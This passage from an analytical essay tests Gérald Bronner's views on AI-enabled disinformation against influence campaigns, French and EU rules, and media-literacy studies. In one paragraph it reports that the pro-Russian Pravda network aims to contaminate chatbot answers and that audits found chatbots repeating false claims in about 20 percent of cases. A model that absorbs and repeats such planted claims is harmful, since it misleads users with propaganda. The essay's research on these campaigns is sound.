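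This is a problem for Bronner, because it suggests that people still treated video as proof. But the researchers ran these experiments before today's video generators existed, and people who know how easy faking has become may accept the excuse more readily. Repeating the video experiment now would test his claim directly. Simon and colleagues doubt that the technology matters much. They note that in 2017 Trump was already questioning the "Access Hollywood" tape, a recording of his remarks about women, and they think such denials depend mainly on partisanship and how much people trust the politician.

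### What real campaigns have achieved

Experiments measure how content affects the people who see it. In a real campaign, how much content the operators produce and how many people it reaches are separate questions from whether it changes anyone's mind.

In their 3 December report to the National Assembly, *L'irruption de l'intelligence artificielle dans les ingérences étrangères*, David and Saint-Paul (2025) call AI a break with the past, because the quantity and quality of fakes have soared while their cost has collapsed. Their main example is Storm-1516, a Russian operation described in May 2025 by Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference. Between August 2023 and March 2025, its operators ran 77 actions against France, Ukraine and other Western countries, using AI to fabricate voices and images and to run disposable accounts. Citing NewsGuard, David and Saint-Paul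 attribute 38,877 posts and 55.8 million views to the campaign. That is about 1,400 views per post, though a view may last only a second and one person can account for many.

The gap between output and reach is even wider for the network of pro-Russian websites known as Pravda or Portal Kombat. Its 193 sites publish about 9,500 articles a day in 48 languages, but people rarely visit them. David and Saint-Paul think its operators mainly want to contaminate the answers chatbots give. NewsGuard's monthly audits found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in about 20 percent of cases. The auditors tested the chatbots on known false stories, so the rate for ordinary questions is probably lower. Even so, the audits are a reason not to rely too much on Élise Hermant's assurance that language models still give weight to official sources.

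David and Saint-Paul report that Viginum judges the effects of such campaigns to be real but so far moderate. They also argue that the operators mainly want to destroy trust in the media and institutions, rather than make people believe particular lies. Such a campaign could succeed even if nobody believed its stories, and counting views would not show whether it had.

Their most striking case is the Romanian presidential election of November 2024. Călin Georgescu, a pro-Russian candidate with about 1 percent in the polls at the start of the month, won 22.94 percent in the first round, which the Constitutional Court then annulled. Romanian intelligence identified about 25,000 TikTok accounts supporting him whose activity had surged in the two weeks before the vote. But people ran much of the campaign that David and Saint-Paul describe. Organisers gave instructions on Telegram and Discord,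 and more than a hundred influencers took part, several of whom said they were paid. The episode is better evidence for the power of astroturfing than of AI, and it is still unclear how many votes the campaign changed.

*Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, which OpenAI published on 8 October 2026, describes two further operations. In the Iranian one, operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). They also generated batches of social media comments, which drew few likes, views or replies. The comments were easy to produce in bulk, but the operators reached more people through outlets that already had an audience, much as Simon and colleagues would expect.

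The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and write scripts for fake recordings. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*, describes a fake recording released during protests in Bolivia, in which a water company employee seemed to say that the government was about to cut off the supply to La Paz. The government issued a denial. OpenAI rated the Russian operation 5 out of 6 for impact and the Iranian one 4, while few campaigns score above 1 or 2. The scale considers signs such as fact-checks and official denials, which are evidence that a story spread but don't measure how many people in La Paz believed it.

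The operators' own records are not reliable evidence of what their campaigns achieved. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT to write updates for their superiors rather than to make fakes, and that they sometimes took credit for events they had not caused.

These cases only partly fit Bronner's remark that humans are disappearing from astroturfing. David and Saint-Paul agree that AI reduces the need for troll farms, but the Russian operators still recruited people in Latin America, who apparently did not know whom they were working for and produced much of the centre's research themselves. According to Antoniuk, OpenAI was most struck by how closely both operations resembled those from before AI. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI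 helped the Iranians write convincingly enough for legitimate outlets to publish them, which he thinks would have been much harder a few years ago. Bronner blames the internet for letting people bypass editors, but the Iranians had the most success with AI when they used it to write articles that editors accepted.

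## The rules and education Bronner proposes

Bronner's most detailed proposals predate ChatGPT. In January 2022, he and the 13 other members of the commission he chaired made 30 recommendations in *Les Lumières à l'ère numérique*. They wanted to limit the spread of content that harms democratic life without restricting free expression. They thought eradicating false information was neither possible nor desirable.

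### Thirty recommendations, none on deepfakes

Several of the recommendations concern what platforms make visible. Popular posts tend to appear higher up, so they gain more views and can look more representative of public opinion than they are. The commission wanted platforms to counter this popularity bias, improve their interfaces and give more prominence to people with relevant expertise. It also wanted influencers to take more responsibility for what they tell their audiences. But it worried about platforms removing too much, and asked them to analyse users' complaints more carefully.

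Other recommendations concern money. Companies often buy online advertising through agencies and automated systems, and may not know that their advertisements appear next to conspiracy theories and help fund them. The commission wanted the advertising industry to take responsibility for this, and encouraged crowdfunding and video platforms to stop financing such content.

The commission was cautious about legal liability. France's press law of 1881 already punishes people who publish false news in bad faith, and the commission advised leaving that provision unchanged. It proposed adding civil liability, so that someone harmed by a false story could sue whoever had knowingly spread it. Liability could depend on how many people the story had reached and how popular its author was. Because courts are slow, the commission also wanted any citizen to be able to turn to Arcom, the French media regulator,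 when a platform mishandled a complaint or removed a post without good reason.

To counter foreign interference, the commission recommended studying past campaigns to protect future elections, sharing data among the people who investigate such campaigns, and setting up a European crisis mechanism. Bronner told the deputies in November 2022 that this was outside his field and referred them to Frédérick Douzet, a specialist who sat on the commission.

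The commission had warned about fake videos in its introduction, but none of the 30 recommendations in its summary deals with them. The last one calls for ethical reflection on the metaverse. The Assemblée nationale's minutes of the November hearing don't mention deepfakes or generative AI either. Some of the measures would still apply to AI. Advertising can fund a false story whether a person or a chatbot wrote it, and researchers need platform data to find automated accounts. Civil liability is harder to apply, since the victim has to find the person responsible and prove bad faith, and people who run fake accounts try to stay hidden.

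### What European law now requires

Tech Policy Press' *The Bronner Report on Disinformation Hints at Macron’s Political Priorities* suggested in 2022 that the recommendations could influence France's position on the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's main law on online platforms, which was still under negotiation. The EU adopted the DSA that October, and it has applied in France since spring 2024. The largest platforms must assess the risks of disinformation on their services and take steps to reduce them. They must also give approved researchers access to data, as the commission had asked. The commission had also wanted the law to name false news likely to disturb public order as objectionable content, but the DSA does not prohibit false information as such.

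The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, fills part of the gap that the commission left on deepfakes. Under Article 50, anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, unless they made it for personal, non-professional purposes. The Act as adopted set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty. The DSA also lists prominent labels on deepfakes among the measures that large platforms can take to reduce risks.

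The disclosure duty mainly affects people willing to obey it. An advertising agency will probably label its synthetic spokesman, but the operators of a campaign such as Storm-1516 will not. Weil, Curien and colleagues point out in *La lutte contre les informations toxiques à l’ère numérique* (2026) that people who make AI disinformation are usually hard to identify and often live outside Europe. Even an honest label has limited effect, since most of the viewers whom Clark and Lewandowsky warned about a deepfake still relied on its content.

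Weil and colleagues also consider enforcement of the DSA too cautious, with penalties that do not really deter companies far richer than their regulators. Bronner had already expressed doubts at the hearing. He praised Europe's efforts, because France alone is too small to negotiate effectively with the platforms, but he doubted that Arcom or any other institution had the means to solve the problem satisfactorily.

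### The Académie's proposals and Bronner's part in them

Since 2023, the AI-specific proposals most closely linked to Bronner have come from two reports by the Académie des technologies, neither of which he wrote. Nicolas Curien, an economist, directed the December 2024 report on generative AI and misinformation, and Bronner was one of its three main reviewers. Thierry Weil and Curien directed the June 2026 report on what they call toxic information. Bronner was a member of its working group, so he is more closely linked to its 11 recommendations, but they are not his own proposals.

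Bronner's own documented contribution in 2026 was an assessment, given to the working group on 1 April, of a critical-thinking training programme he had started. He had already recommended such training to the deputies in 2022.

The Académie's members went much further on AI. Curien and colleagues proposed ChatPedia, a generative AI tool for schools that teachers and pupils would use and improve together. They also wanted an observatory to test popular language models regularly and publish the biases in their answers. Weil and colleagues would ask the makers of the most powerful models to propose ways to include a range of views in answers on matters of public debate, perhaps by having a second model contradict the first. These ideas address the influence of chatbots that people consult by choice.

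The proposal most relevant to Bronner's warnings about fake accounts is the "artificiality score", which appears in both reports. Once a post had spread beyond a certain threshold, very large platforms would have to display the estimated probability that AI made the content and the estimated probability that coordinated fake accounts made it go viral. Weil and colleagues compare this to banks, which must assign a risk score to each account and transaction to detect money laundering and can be fined more than a billion euros if they fail. They believe platforms already have suitable tools. In November 2025, for example, X revealed the location of accounts, and many that were active in American politics turned out to be in Africa or India.

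The second probability would help more with the problem Bronner describes. People often use AI for ordinary, accurate posts, so readers learn little about whether a post is true from knowing that a machine wrote it. If they know that fake accounts promoted it, they have reason not to treat its popularity as evidence of what other people think.

Errors could be a serious problem, though. Suppose fake accounts are behind 100 of every 1,000 viral posts, and the software catches 80 of them but also flags 5 percent of the rest. It would flag 125 posts, and 45 of those, more than a third, would have become popular without help from fake accounts. Showing a probability instead of a verdict would help if the probabilities were accurate and readers understood them.

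Other institutions have focused on monitoring. In a summary the Sénat (2026) published in July, a committee recommended creating an independent disinformation observatory before the next presidential election, as a counterpart to Viginum. According to Weil and colleagues, Arcom also wants a national observatory.

### A burglary without a burglar

In *Apocalypse cognitive*, Bronner writes of the "burglary" of people's attention. The sociologist Dominique Boullier argued in April 2021, nine months before the commission reported, that Bronner had misidentified its cause. Boullier called it a burglary without a burglar, because Bronner blamed appetites that humans have had since prehistory and hardly discussed the companies that profit from them. Boullier dates the problem to the end of the 2000s, when YouTube, Facebook and Twitter began to sell advertising based on measured reactions and so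 had a reason to provoke them. He objected that governments can do nothing about the problem if its cause lies in fixed features of the brain.

Boullier also disputed Bronner's use of Vosoughi and colleagues' research on Twitter. They linked the faster spread of false stories to the stories' novelty, which in Boullier's view has nothing to do with credulity. People can pass on a surprising story without believing it.

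Bronner's testimony in 2022 partly answers the objection, whether or not he had Boullier in mind, because it assigns some blame to the platforms. He told the deputies that the platforms' business model depends on capturing attention, that their algorithms therefore promote messages likely to anger people, and that these companies hold political power without any legitimacy. But he still explained the success of such messages by the brain's interest in conflict, and his remedies were milder than Boullier's. He favoured negotiating with the companies, was fairly optimistic about the commitments they had made, and wanted them to hire many more human moderators in each country. Boullier had already proposed four ways of breaking up the platforms and changes to their interfaces.

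The disagreement affects the choice between teaching and regulation. If people mostly share false stories as a quick reaction to something surprising, slowing down sharing may achieve more than lessons in reasoning. If they would look for the same stories on any platform, redesigning platforms will achieve less, and it makes more sense to improve how people judge what they find.

A simulation described by Stéphane Andrieux, in an annex to the report by Weil and colleagues, offers some support to each side. Researchers built a minimal social network whose users were simulated by language models and could only post, repost and follow one another. Even without a recommendation algorithm, like-minded users clustered together, a few users received most of the attention, and extreme voices gained reach. This suggests that changing the algorithms would not be enough. But reposting is also a feature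 that designers chose, and it is the kind of propagation that Boullier wants sociologists to study. The evidence is limited because the experiment was small and its users were simulated.

### Teaching people to doubt their intuitions

Bronner prefers teaching partly because he considers it the least dangerous way for a democracy to regulate a market of opinions. He told the deputies that "lazy thinking" predicts belief in false information better than political views or education. False stories often agree with people's intuitions, and he believes that with practice people can learn when not to trust those intuitions. He calls this "methodical thinking". For example, people can learn not to assume that one thing causes another just because the two occur together. Bronner wants schools to teach methodical thinking alongside media education, which covers how pupils' information environment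 works, including its algorithms.

Bronner proposed teaching reasoning within existing school subjects rather than as a new one. Teachers would report where pupils regularly have difficulty, and experts would work out what kinds of reasoning cause the trouble. Teachers of all subjects would then practise that reasoning with their pupils whenever it came up, starting in the first year of secondary school, at about age 11. The main cost would be training the teachers. Bronner also wanted courses for adults, saying that elderly people share the most false information.

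Annie Genevard, a deputy and teacher, asked how such lessons could stay neutral. Bronner replied that errors of reasoning are errors whatever a person's politics. Caroline Parmentier, of the far-right Rassemblement National, asked who decides what counts as a conspiracy theory. He answered that he judges the quality of the argument offered as proof, not whether a conspiracy exists.

His answers are convincing for mistakes such as confusing correlation with cause. They are less helpful against deepfakes, because someone can reason soundly from a fake recording. Pupils then need to ask where the recording came from and who has confirmed it, which is closer to media education. Weil and colleagues suggest that secondary school pupils try manipulation themselves, working in groups to persuade their classmates with generative AI and even deepfakes.

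Bronner's point about lazy thinking also does not show that lessons can cure it. He admitted that data on the effects of this teaching were scarce, though he found them fairly encouraging, and he worried that nobody was measuring the results. He also warned that pupils must not come away distrusting every source.

Guess, Lerner and colleagues (2020), in *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news in the United States and India*, tested short tips, modelled on a Facebook campaign, for spotting false news. In relative terms, the tips improved people's ability to tell mainstream from false headlines by 26.5 percent in the United States and 17.5 percent among highly educated Indians, but had no effect in a largely rural part of northern India. The American gain was still measurable several weeks later. The tips also made people more doubtful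 of mainstream headlines, although the effect on false headlines was larger.

Hoes and colleagues (2024) found the same side effect in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, with 6,127 participants in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Media literacy tips, fact-checks and news coverage of misinformation all reduced belief in false claims but also made true ones less credible.

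Longer teaching may work better. For *Countering Misinformation Early* (2025), Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues tested a four-month course on health misinformation with 13,500 pupils in 583 villages in the Indian state of Bihar. The pupils who took it became better at telling true from false information, and still were four months later. They also became better at judging political information, which the course had not covered, and their parents improved as well.

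This supports Bronner's expectation that people learn through repeated practice and apply what they learn to new subjects. But the pupils in Bihar took a dedicated course, whereas he wants to spread the teaching across existing lessons, an approach that a French school would have to test separately. The course also dealt with false claims rather than fake recordings, so its results don't show whether such teaching would help pupils faced with a deepfake.
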